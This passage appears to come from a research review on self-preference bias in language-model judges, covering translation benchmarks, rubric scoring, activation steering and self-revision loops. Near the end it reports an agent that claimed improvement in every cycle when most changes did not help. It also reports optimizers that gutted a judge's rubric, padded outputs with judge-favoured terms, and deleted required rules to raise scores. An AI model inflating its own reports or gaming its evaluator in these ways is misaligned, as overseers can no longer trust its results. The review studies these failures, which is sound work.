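Chen, Panickssery and their colleagues could object that the control matches answers only by whether they lost to the same rival, and two losing answers needn't be equally bad. This matters most for the news summaries, where GPT-4 picked other models' losing summaries about 18 to 23 points more often than its own. Those summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all released after GPT-4, and may have been better than GPT-4's. If so, the control would hide any self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter ways of matching the answers and got similar results with more uncertainty. Those results are more reassuring for maths and code, where a program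 can check the answer, than for summaries, where GPT-5 supplied the reference verdicts.

Some samples are also small. The 20-point excess for Qwen2.5 72B in maths comes from an average of only 20 wrong answers, because a strong model makes few mistakes. The largest excesses mostly occur in the larger models, which developers are more likely to choose as judges.

Another possible reply is that the cause matters on a leaderboard but not when a model revises its own draft. On a leaderboard, ordinary errors benefit competitors too, so only the excess in its own favour moves the judge's own model up. A model revising its own draft has no competitors. If it approves 40% of its bad answers, those answers stay, whether it prefers its own writing or just fails to detect their faults. The control therefore makes self-preference look like a smaller problem for rankings but doesn't make self-evaluation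 loops any safer.

### Possible causes

One explanation is that models recognize their own text. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more, and that fine-tuning could strengthen both tendencies. The fine-tuning result is better evidence than the correlation alone, but training a model to identify its style may separately change how much it favours that style. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no sign of self-preference on the same kind of summaries. If that control matched the summaries fairly, there was little self-preference for recognition to explain.

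A judge could also favour its own text without recognizing it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in models that judge image captions. A model tends to write text to which it assigns a high probability, and it still assigns that text a high probability when judging it later. Earlier studies found that judges give such text higher scores. But perplexity explained only a small part of a judge's preferences in the English–Chinese comparisons described earlier, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

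Chen and colleagues tested whether style matters by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" or humorous style. With the attractive style, the DBG score of the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7% to 7.2%, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3% to 1.4%. Training two different models on the same data also reduced the bias in both, perhaps because their answers became more alike. These results suggest that a judge responds partly to features of its own writing that another model could copy. But rewriting by a strong model may also narrow the quality gap between the answers. The weaker model would then deserve more wins, and its DBG score would fall even if it had been picking winners at random. Chen and colleagues report that the rewriting hardly changed the content, which makes a large change in quality less likely, but the writing may still have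 improved.

They also found that when a model produced its verdict, its attention mechanism gave more weight to the words in its own answers. This may help cause the preference, but it could equally be a side effect.

If self-preference comes from style or training data, judges should favour related models too. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found this for Claude and GPT judges, but not for Llama or Mistral. Koyama and colleagues tested 12 models that wrote and scored 54,000 captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well all 12 judges rated each writer, they found that every model rated its own captions higher than the other judges' scores would predict. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions by other models in the LLaVA family.

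Koyama and colleagues suggest that the family preference comes from shared training data and from reused connectors, the parts that link a model's image processing to its language processing. They didn't retrain the models without the shared parts, so this remains a plausible guess. Their method also treats the average of the 12 judges as the correct verdict. If several judges from one family share a preference, it shifts the average and hides some of the bias.

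### Scoring against a list of yes-or-no criteria

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that a text either meets or doesn't. A criterion such as "contains no commas" leaves little room for taste, so using a rubric might eliminate self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 judges on two sets of tasks where a program could determine the right verdict. In IFEval, models must follow instructions such as avoiding commas, and in LiveCodeBench, they must write code that passes a series of tests.

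They looked at criteria that a text had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, eight judges had ratios significantly above 1. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5.

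GPT-5's ratio of 20 sounds worse than it is. Its verdicts were correct 97% of the time, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and this small denominator makes the ratio large. A judge that passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would have the same ratio. GPT-5's own code also probably fails in subtler ways than a weaker model's, which would make its failures harder for any judge to notice. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 doesn't control for it.

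HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria, many of which call for judgement. Self-preference changed models' scores on it by up to 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five other models did, which could decide a close ranking. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more strictly than those of unrelated models. The panel's majority vote served as the correct verdict, so these results measure how far a judge differs from other models, not necessarily from doctors.

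Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit. It was also stronger for criteria about communication or about when to send someone to emergency care than for those about accuracy. On IFEval, dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced the bias.

Scoring with a rubric produced about as much self-preference as asking for a single score, but much less than asking the judge to choose between two answers. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference further but did not remove it. Most of the benefit came from including accurate judges, while mixing families contributed less.

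A developer who needs pairwise verdicts can also split the comparison into separate criteria. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, though more than half of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

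### Changing the model's internal activations

Barzdukas and colleagues tried to remove self-preference using activation steering. As a model reads a text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which determine what it writes next. In activation steering, a developer adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations each time the model runs, without changing the model's weights.

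They made the vectors in two ways. In the simpler one, they subtracted the average activations for biased verdicts from the average for unbiased ones. In the other, they optimized a vector to make the model choose the rival's summary where it had wrongly chosen its own. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the judge on examples of good and bad verdicts. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each method reversed when the prompt didn't reveal who wrote the summaries.

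| Method | Undeserved wins | Deserved wins | Correct choices of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |
| Vector from averages | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Vector from optimization | 97 | 47 | 50 |

Both vectors reversed nearly all the undeserved wins, but they also reversed many correct verdicts. The vector from averages comes close to making the judge always choose the rival, which would reverse every win, deserved or not.

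The judge in the opening example was right in 54 + 24 = 78 of its 100 comparisons. If each method reversed its verdicts at these rates and did not change the six missed wins, the vector from averages would lower the number of correct verdicts to about 41, and the vector from optimization would lower it to about 56. Fine-tuning would leave it at 78, because the new errors would cancel the corrections. Steering would work better on a judge with fewer deserved wins, so its value depends on how often the judge's own answer is the best one.

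Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that a single vector can't separate deserved from undeserved self-preference because the model may represent them in more complicated ways. They tested only one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, mainly on one set of news articles. Roytburg and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the steering experiments, later warned that such remedies may correct for uncertainty instead of the judge's preference for its own text.

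## Self-preference when models translate, write tests and mark them

The tests of self-preference described so far mostly used questions and texts that people had chosen. A developer comparing translation systems for Bemba, a language of Zambia, may not have suitable texts. The cheap solution is to have a language model write the texts and then mark the translations. If that model is also one of the systems in the comparison, it can favour itself by writing texts that suit it and by marking its own translations generously.

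Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured both effects in Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. They tested translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, and from English into Bemba and Aymara, with 200 texts for each of the six directions. All three models translated every text, under three arrangements:

- One of the models writes the texts, and MetricX, a trained metric, marks the translations.
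- One of the models marks the translations, but the texts come from FLORES-200, a collection written by people.
- One of the models writes the texts and marks the translations.

The prompt for writing a text specified a topic, length and style, to keep the texts varied. The prompt for marking asked for a score from 1 to 6. For each text, Xu and colleagues turned the three translations' scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, and then averaged the ranks over all the texts. They defined

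bias = a model's average rank in its own test − its average rank in the other models' tests.

The table gives the results when each model both wrote and marked its test, averaged over the four translation directions into English. A negative bias means that the model ranks itself higher than its peers rank it.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
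| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

For Gemini, the calculation is

1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457) / 2 = −0.261.

Without ties, the ranks in each column would average 2. They average about 1.4, so ties must have been common, with tied translations sharing the better rank.

Every model came first in its own test, including Claude, which came last in the other two. The one exception to the pattern of bias was Gemini on Kurdish, with a bias of +0.005. Xu and colleagues suggest that models know Kurdish better than the other three languages and so write more varied texts in it. But Claude's bias on Kurdish was still −0.425, so this explanation fits Gemini much better than Claude.

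### Bias from writing and bias from marking

The other two arrangements show how much bias comes from each role. These figures are also for translation into English.

| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Marks the translations only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because writing the texts and marking produced more bias than writing alone for all three models. But compared with marking alone, doing both increased only Claude's bias and slightly reduced that of Gemini and GPT-4.1. The human-written texts differ from the models' own, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable. The results show that having a model mark its own test adds bias, but not that replacing its texts with human ones would remove much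 of it.

### Why the bias is larger in some languages

A model might gain an advantage by avoiding anything it can't translate. Xu and colleagues first had each model write a text and its reference translation together, which encourages it to choose easy material. When Gemini wrote only the Bemba text, MetricX gave the translations an average error score of 8.49. When Gemini also wrote the reference, the score fell to 2.73. For Claude's texts, it fell only from 4.07 to 3.89. But the bias remained when the models wrote only the Bemba texts, at −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude, so easy material can't be the whole explanation.

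Xu and colleagues give more weight to repetition. A model trained on little Bemba may reuse a few words and constructions, whatever the topic. Its texts then have a recognizable style, and the same model may translate them better and score them higher. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts shared more character sequences with its own texts on other topics than with the other models' texts. All three models also used a less varied vocabulary than the human writers of FLORES-200.

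Gemini's Aymara text about mobile phones ended by repeating the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, but Gemini's own translation of it read sensibly, ending with "carrying out various other activities". By Xu and colleagues' measure, 22.3% of Gemini's texts in the two languages were this repetitive, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

These breakdowns can explain only a small part of the bias. The published percentages imply that Gemini removed the repetition from about 12 of its 89 repetitive texts, while GPT-4.1 removed it from 8 of them and Claude from 5. GPT-4.1 had no such advantage with its own repetitive texts. Claude wrote no repetitive texts, yet it had the largest bias when it both wrote and marked the test.

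Reversing the translation direction gives better evidence. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, their vocabularies were about equally varied, and every model's bias was between −0.15 and +0.15. The theory predicts this, since the models write English well. But the bias was also much smaller in this direction when the models only marked translations of human-written texts. GPT-4.1's bias, for example, was −0.44 for translation into English and +0.05 for translation out of it. The models didn't write those texts, so their writing can't explain the difference.

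Self-preference may also arise because a model repeats its own misreadings when it marks, as described earlier. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, but if each model misreads different sentences, these repeated misreadings would produce a bias even with human-written texts.

They tested whether more varied texts help. From each model's 200 texts in Bemba and Aymara, they selected the 50 least like the model's other texts and compared them with 50 chosen at random.

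| Who marks | Texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| MetricX | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |
| The model itself | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| The model itself | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

Choosing varied texts reduced the bias somewhat when MetricX was the judge. When the models marked their own tests, it reduced Gemini's bias but made almost no difference to the other two. It also requires a developer to generate four times as many texts as the test needs. Using a different model to mark the test is likely to help more.

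### When the peers are biased too

The bias formula treats the other models' rankings as the truth, because nobody collected human ratings of these translations. This can make an impartial model look biased. Suppose three models translate equally well. Two of them rank themselves first and tie the others for second, while the third ties all three for first. The third model ranks itself 1 but the others rank it 2, so its bias is −1 even though it favoured nobody.

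One way to check for this is to compare each pair of systems using only the third model's test, since that model has no translation in the pair. In GPT-4.1's test, Gemini's average rank was 0.27 better than Claude's. In Claude's test, Claude's was 0.33 better than Gemini's. Claude's test also ranked Claude well ahead of GPT-4.1, while Gemini's test ranked GPT-4.1 slightly ahead. The evidence that Claude prefers itself therefore doesn't depend on its rivals preferring themselves. The evidence is weaker for Gemini, which beat Claude by 0.34 in its own test, only slightly more than in GPT-4.1's.

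When Xu and colleagues tested Chinese–English, a high-resource pair, each model again gave its own translations the highest score, but the differences were tiny. Gemini, for example, gave its own translations an average of 6.000 out of 6 and the other two models' translations 5.998. Almost every translation scored near the top of the scale, so the test couldn't have revealed much bias even if it existed.

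Open questions to a chatbot allow more varied answers. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with models writing questions for one another and marking the answers. Gemini's bias was close to zero in English and Korean but −0.385 in Bemba, and Claude's followed a similar pattern. GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in all three languages, so a judge can be biased even in a well-resourced language.

The three models agreed much more when none of them was being ranked. In Bemba, all three put the open models Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B in the same order, with similar average ranks. These open models also differed more in quality, which made them easier to rank. A developer choosing between open models can therefore use a stronger outside model as the judge with less risk.

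### A much smaller effect in M-GATE

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) found far less self-preference with a different test design. Each model translates an English sentence into one of 29 languages and then, in a separate request, translates the result back into English. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compare the two English sentences and score from 1 to 5 how well the meaning survived. For most sentences, they also see a note explaining what meaning must survive.

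For each response, Burkert and colleagues compared each judge's score with the average of the other two. Judges gave models from their own developer an extra 0.025 points on average. When a judge scored its own responses, the advantage was 0.035 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.014 to 0.056. The preference for models from the same developer came mostly from Google's judge, and the other two showed little or none.

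These figures can't be compared directly with Xu and colleagues', which are differences in rank. In the Chinese–English test, a lead of only 0.002 points put Gemini first. Still, an advantage of 0.035 points is less than 1% of M-GATE's scale, and the models' average scores differed by far more.

The design probably explains much of the difference. M-GATE's judges read only English, so they can't repeat a misreading of Bemba or Khmer, and the note tells them what to look for. People also reviewed and revised the English sentences, and every model translated the same ones. But comparing two English sentences doesn't show whether the translation in between is good. A model may use a word in Khmer that no Khmer speaker would understand and then translate it back correctly. This could inflate any model's score, even if its developer has no judge on the panel.

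### Self-preference or a generous judge

Bhardwaj and colleagues report a larger gap, which they call self-preference, in their work on Sanskrit. Their system uses Gemma models to write the translations and another copy of Gemma to judge the drafts. GPT-4o mini then scores the finished translations. Across 12 versions of the system, the Gemma judge's average score was between 1.94 and 6.79 points higher than GPT-4o mini's on a 100-point scale.

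It could also be general leniency, because both judges scored only translations by Gemma models. To tell the two apart, a researcher could have both judges score translations by an unrelated model too and calculate

self-preference = judges' gap on Gemma's translations − judges' gap on the unrelated model's translations.

If the Gemma judge scored Gemma's translations 5 points higher than GPT-4o mini did, and scored the unrelated model's translations 4 points higher, only the 1-point difference would be evidence of self-preference.

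Leniency alone doesn't explain why the gap varied so much between versions. It was largest in the version that writes five drafts of each verse and keeps the one the Gemma judge scores highest. The Gemma judge's average was about 4.3 points higher for this version than for the simplest one, while GPT-4o mini's was only 0.3 higher. Choosing the highest of five scores favours drafts that the judge has scored too high by mistake, so the gap would grow even if the judge had no preference for Gemma's writing. Bhardwaj and colleagues were right to report only GPT-4o mini's scores, since the Gemma judge had helped choose the translations.

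### Panels of judges from different developers

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest replacing their single final judge with a panel. Averaging several judges' scores reduces self-preference because at most one judge comes from the same developer as the model being scored. Suppose judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each give their own developer's models three extra points. After averaging, those models each keep one extra point. The three developers are even with one another, but a model from Mistral, which has no judge on the panel, is still a point behind. In M-GATE, which tests models from 13 developers, this remaining advantage was only about 0.01 points.

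The judges may not favour themselves equally. Averaging all three columns in Xu and colleagues' first table gives Gemini a rank of 1.396, GPT-4.1 1.418 and Claude 1.490. The order is the same when each model's own test is left out, but including those tests narrows the gap between Claude and Gemini from 0.190 to 0.094 because Claude favours itself more strongly. A developer could leave out a model's own judge when scoring that model, but would then have to adjust for differences in how generously the remaining judges score.

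Averaging also reduces random errors, but only the part that the judges don't share. If each judge's errors have the same standard deviation and every pair of judges' errors has a correlation of ρ, then

error of the average = error of one judge × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / number of judges).

Suppose each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging three judges' scores reduces this to 5.8 points if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 8.2 if each pair of judges has an error correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more judges cannot reduce it below 7.1. Judges from different developers may still share errors, because they learn from much of the same text.

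M-GATE's check against human raters suggests that its judges share some errors. Three professional linguists scored 300 of the English sentence pairs. On average, the judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.83, and the linguists' at 0.71. If both groups had measured the same thing and made independent errors, the average of the three judges should have correlated at about 0.91 with the average of the three linguists, but the actual correlation was 0.78. That is still good agreement, but the judges' agreement with one another overstates how closely they match people.

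The judges also gave scores that were 0.21 points lower than the linguists' on average, and adding similar judges wouldn't correct this. Burkert and colleagues say that it doesn't affect the ranking of models, because the same panel scores all of them. But the difference was about 0.3 points in high- and mid-resource languages and zero in low-resource ones, so the panel may understate the gap in quality between these groups of languages. Some of this could come from the sample, which contained equal numbers of low and high scores. In a language where most translations are good, a low score is more likely to be the judges' mistake.

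A clearer example of a shared error comes from the Last Translation Benchmark, a set of difficult texts that Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected from volunteers. In one English sentence, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all used a Czech word for female nurses. A judge that also associates nurses with women may miss the error, and the other judges on its panel may miss it too.

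Six AI judges from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba scored translations of the benchmark's most useful texts. All six gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations a higher average score than the human translations, with an average lead of about 7 points out of 100. Human annotators who scored a sample rated the human translations higher, by 81.4 to 77.0, so a panel of all six judges would have picked the wrong winner. Volunteers had chosen texts that most leading models translate badly, so judges probably share fewer errors on ordinary text.

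Telling the judges what to check did help. Each text comes with one or more rules written by the volunteer, for example that the Czech word for the nurses must not be feminine. With these rules, all six judges passed at least 90% of the human translations and no more than 44% of Gemini's. The human translations had to pass the rules to enter the benchmark, so their high pass rate is expected, but the annotators also preferred them before seeing the rules.

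The rules also reduced self-preference. Zouhar and colleagues used a measure similar to Xu and colleagues', but expressed it as a percentage, with positive numbers indicating self-preference. Gemma 4's fell from 27.6% to 8.9%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 14.7% to 8.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its own translations lower than the other judges did, with or without the rules.

The drawback is that someone who knows both languages has to write a rule for each difficulty. Models were poor at anticipating these difficulties. The share of translations that passed the volunteers' rules rose from 7.2% to only 12.9% when models wrote their own rules before translating, but to 89.8% when they saw the volunteers' rules first.

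## Letting a model revise its work on its own verdict

The volunteers' rules in the Last Translation Benchmark told a model what it had to get right. Most texts come without such rules, so a developer who wants a better translation may have the model look for its own mistakes and fix them. In the version of self-refinement that Xu and colleagues tested in *Pride and Prejudice*,

1. the model translates the source text;
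2. it lists the errors in its translation, which determine an MQM score;
3. it writes a revised translation using that list;
4. it lists the errors in the revision, which gives a new score;
5. the revision replaces the old translation only if its score is higher;
6. the loop returns to step 3 until it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The model sees only the latest translation and the latest feedback, so it can't tell when it is undoing an earlier correction.

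The loop depends on the model's verdict twice. If the model misses an error in step 2, it has no reason to correct it in step 3, and if it scores too generously in step 4, a bad revision can replace a better one. Early results with Self-Refine, a version of the loop introduced by Madaan and colleagues in 2023, suggest that finding errors is the harder part. Self-Refine greatly improved dialogue replies, but in maths it raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. GPT-4 had little room to improve, but GPT-3.5 started at 64.1% and didn't improve at all. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) attributes the small gains in maths to the models' limited ability to identify their errors.

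### Ten rounds of revision

Xu and colleagues published their experiment in 2024, and all six of their models are now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. The models translated 100 texts each from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian into English and revised them for up to ten rounds. Xu and colleagues avoided pairs such as Chinese–English because GPT-4 already translated them so well that revision could add little. They defined

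bias = average of (the model's score for its own text − the text's true quality score).

Both scores run from −25 to 0, so a bias of 10 means the model overlooks the equivalent of two major errors per text. For three of the models, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba–English translations before and after the ten rounds.

| Model | Human score, before | Human score, after | Own score, before | Own score, after | Bias, before | Bias, after |
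|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 | −15.1 | −6.92 | −0.52 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini Pro | −17.3 | −18.3 | −8.92 | −0.72 | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −22.2 | −21.9 | −2.61 | −0.03 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

All three models rated their final translations as nearly perfect. The human scores hardly changed, except for Gemini's, which fell by a point. Gemini's average scores before revision imply a bias of about 8.4, not the published 9.62, which would make the increase slightly larger. GPT-3.5's bias rose least only because the model had rated its translations as almost flawless from the start.

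In the earlier example of the diabetic mice, GPT-4's first revision changed "four rats without diabetes" to "four healthy rats", and its second changed that to "four non-diabetic rats". Likewise, "he added" became "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". Neither revision corrected the meaning, and the human score stayed near −11 while GPT-4's own score rose to 0.

The human evidence is thin. Only one person scored the translations, so nobody knows how far a second person would have agreed, and a small improvement could go undetected in 50 sentences. The annotator also judged each translation against an English reference. For everything else, Xu and colleagues used BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference. They converted its scores to the MQM scale by matching percentiles, so a BLEURT score higher than 80% of the others became the MQM score higher than 80% of the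 others. They based the conversion on 28,125 translations from the 2022 WMT competition. If the conversion fits Yoruba or Igbo badly, the estimated size of the bias will be wrong, but a poor fit wouldn't easily explain why the models' scores kept rising while BLEURT's stayed flat.

The loop worked better when errors were easier to find. In another task, the models had to write a text containing about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 used all the words in only about 2% of its first attempts but in about 20% by the fifth round, because many words were missing and the omissions were easy to detect. After that, coverage stopped improving, and the model continued to overrate its own texts. GPT-4 started at about 40% and had more trouble detecting the few words it had left out.

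### Why the highest score is too high

As with the five drafts of each Sanskrit verse, selection alone would cause some of this inflation, even without self-preference. As an illustration, suppose that a first draft and nine revisions are all equally good. The judge's errors on the ten texts are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The winner is the text with the largest of the ten errors, which averages about 1.54s, so

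expected overrating = 1.54 × s.

If s is 4 points, the winner's score will be about 6.2 points too high on average, although the text is no better than the first draft. With 32 candidates, the average error rises to about 2.07s, or 8.3 points.

Real candidates differ in quality, so selection can also do some good. If their true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of q, the winner's score exceeds the average candidate's true quality by

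1.54 × √(q² + s²).

Only the fraction q² / (q² + s²) of the gap between the winner's score and the average quality is real improvement. With q = 3 and s = 4, the winner scores 7.7 points above the average, of which 2.8 are real improvement and 4.9 are error.

An error that the judge makes on every candidate won't change which one wins, but it will go uncorrected. For example, if GPT-4 always takes the Yoruba phrase for "four months old" to mean "four", it will overrate all ten translations equally.

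Xu and colleagues also had three open models each produce between 1 and 32 translations of the same Yoruba text and keep the one it scored highest. Going from one candidate to 32 raised the bias from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeekMoE, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 8.75 to 20.9 for Llama 2 7B. Selection can explain much of the increase, but not the bias with a single candidate, because there was nothing to select.

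General leniency could explain that initial bias, though another test makes this less likely for GPT-4 and Gemini. They scored Yoruba–English translations from a separate system, MADLAD-400, more harshly than BLEURT did. After they paraphrased those translations, their bias rose, mainly because the paraphrases were worse but the models rated them as better.

A developer shouldn't use the loop's final score to decide whether the loop worked, because choosing text by a judge's scores inflates those scores. A judge that wasn't used to choose the text can avoid this inflation, though it may misread the text in the same ways as the first judge.

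### What newer models improve

Revision improves translations by newer models, but mostly in how they read. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, on literary texts in seven language pairs. One instruction asked only for a better translation, and another had the model list its errors before revising. Neither method used a score to decide whether to keep a revision, so the study tests how well models find and fix errors, but not the acceptance rule.

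Professional translators assessed more than a million words of output from four of the models. The table shows how many points each score changed from the first translation.

| Model | Instruction | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Improve | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | List errors first | +5.5 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Improve | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
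| DeepSeek-V3 | List errors first | +1.7 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Improve | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | List errors first | +3.3 | −1.5 | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Improve | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | List errors first | +8.4 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +1.3 |

Accuracy fell slightly for three of the four models, whichever instruction they received. It improved only for GPT-OSS-120B, whose first translations were by far the worst. When the instruction was simply to improve the translation, the translators' scores for the other three models rose more for style and terminology than for fluency, although Tan and colleagues emphasize the gains in fluency.

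Asking the models to list their errors first didn't beat the plain request overall, and the errors they listed overlapped little with those a separate judge found. But listing errors first made accuracy slightly better for all four models. That small gain might be worth clumsier prose in a medical leaflet, though someone revising a novel would probably choose the plain request.

The effect of revision also differs between languages, which the average doesn't show. In a separate test, translators compared DeepSeek-V3's first translations with its fourth revisions. Leaving out ties, they preferred the revision for accuracy in 37 of 40 Spanish passages but only 14 of 27 German ones. For fluency, they preferred it in nearly every case in both languages.

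Tan and colleagues looked for signs that the models were repairing specific errors. They found that DeepSeek-V3's confidence in a word predicted no better than chance whether it would change that word, whereas a model that revised like a human editor might concentrate on words it had been unsure of. After revision, DeepSeek-V3 assigned the translation a higher probability as target-language text, but often a lower probability as a translation of the source. It seems to have moved the text towards its own preferred style. Some explanations of self-preference suggest that models also give higher scores to text they find probable. If so, this kind of revision would raise the model's score for its own translation without correcting the meaning.

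Training a model to reason before answering does not ensure that it will check its translations without a separate loop. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that switching on explicit reasoning did not improve translation quality, and that the models' reasoning lacked revision and self-correction. Quality improved with a structured form of reasoning that made the model revise repeatedly.

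*Remedy-R* (2025) reports a more favourable result for self-evaluation. Its model, trained to evaluate translations by reasoning about them, revised translations using its own analysis about as well as the original translator did using the same analysis. It therefore needn't be a problem for one model to both judge and revise if its analysis is good enough, though Remedy-R was specially trained to produce that analysis.

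### An agent that always reported progress

The same problem can arise when a model works on a longer task by itself. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an AI agent edit a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator calculated the sign-ups from features such as page size, text length, the number of steps and whether there was a clear sign-up button. The agent couldn't see the simulator or its formula.

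In each cycle, the agent made a change and an evaluator decided whether to keep it. Park and Choi compared three evaluators, testing each in three runs of six cycles. The first relied on the agent's own claim that the change was an improvement. The second was a stronger model that read the pages and the changes and was told to reject a change unless there was good evidence for it. The third kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

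| Evaluator | Accepted changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them sign-ups fell or stayed the same. In one run that relied on the agent's claims, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing unnecessary steps and adding a clear button. The agent then added a testimonial and other common marketing features, and sign-ups fell to 91. These additions were plausible, but the site already had the improvements that mattered most.

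The stronger model was a better evaluator, but it still accepted 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 37.5% of those that did. When Park and Choi gave it a different task with five visible requirements, such as an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text, it made no errors. Half of the changes accepted based on the agent's own claims still achieved nothing. So the judge was reliable when the page contained all the information it needed, but it couldn't work out from the page how the simulated visitors would respond.

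A model judging a translation can detect some errors by rereading, such as a missing date. But if it can't interpret a Yoruba phrase, rereading the sentence won't supply the meaning.

This is a small pilot with one agent, and the effect sizes depend on a formula that Park and Choi wrote. By definition, the evaluator that used simulated sign-ups couldn't accept a harmful change, so its 0% isn't a finding. The evaluator that relied on the agent's own claim accepted everything because the agent always claimed success. It didn't use a separate score like the one in Xu and colleagues' loop.

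Even the real outcome can be a poor target. When the agent removed email verification, simulated sign-ups rose. The stronger model rejected the change because it might only bring in unverified accounts, and a real business might well have rejected it too.

### When the judge's mistakes steer the loop

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven kinds of failure from months of running loops in which one model rewrites another's prompt to raise its score. The work involved contracts, legal compliance and code, not translation, but some of the failures could occur in any loop of this kind.

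In one case, a judge rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's prompt to bring the ratings closer to reference ratings. The second model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped returning usable ratings, and the program reading its answers filled in a 3 each time. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop adopted the broken prompt.

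In another case, the optimizer began every explanation with a stock introduction full of terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding problems in contracts. A translation loop could fail in a similar way if its judge rewarded literary vocabulary and the reviser kept adding it.

Errors in the supposedly correct answers also caused damage, so an outside signal protects a loop only if someone has checked it. A data-processing bug labelled a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The optimizer then treated a correct warning about the missing clauses as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

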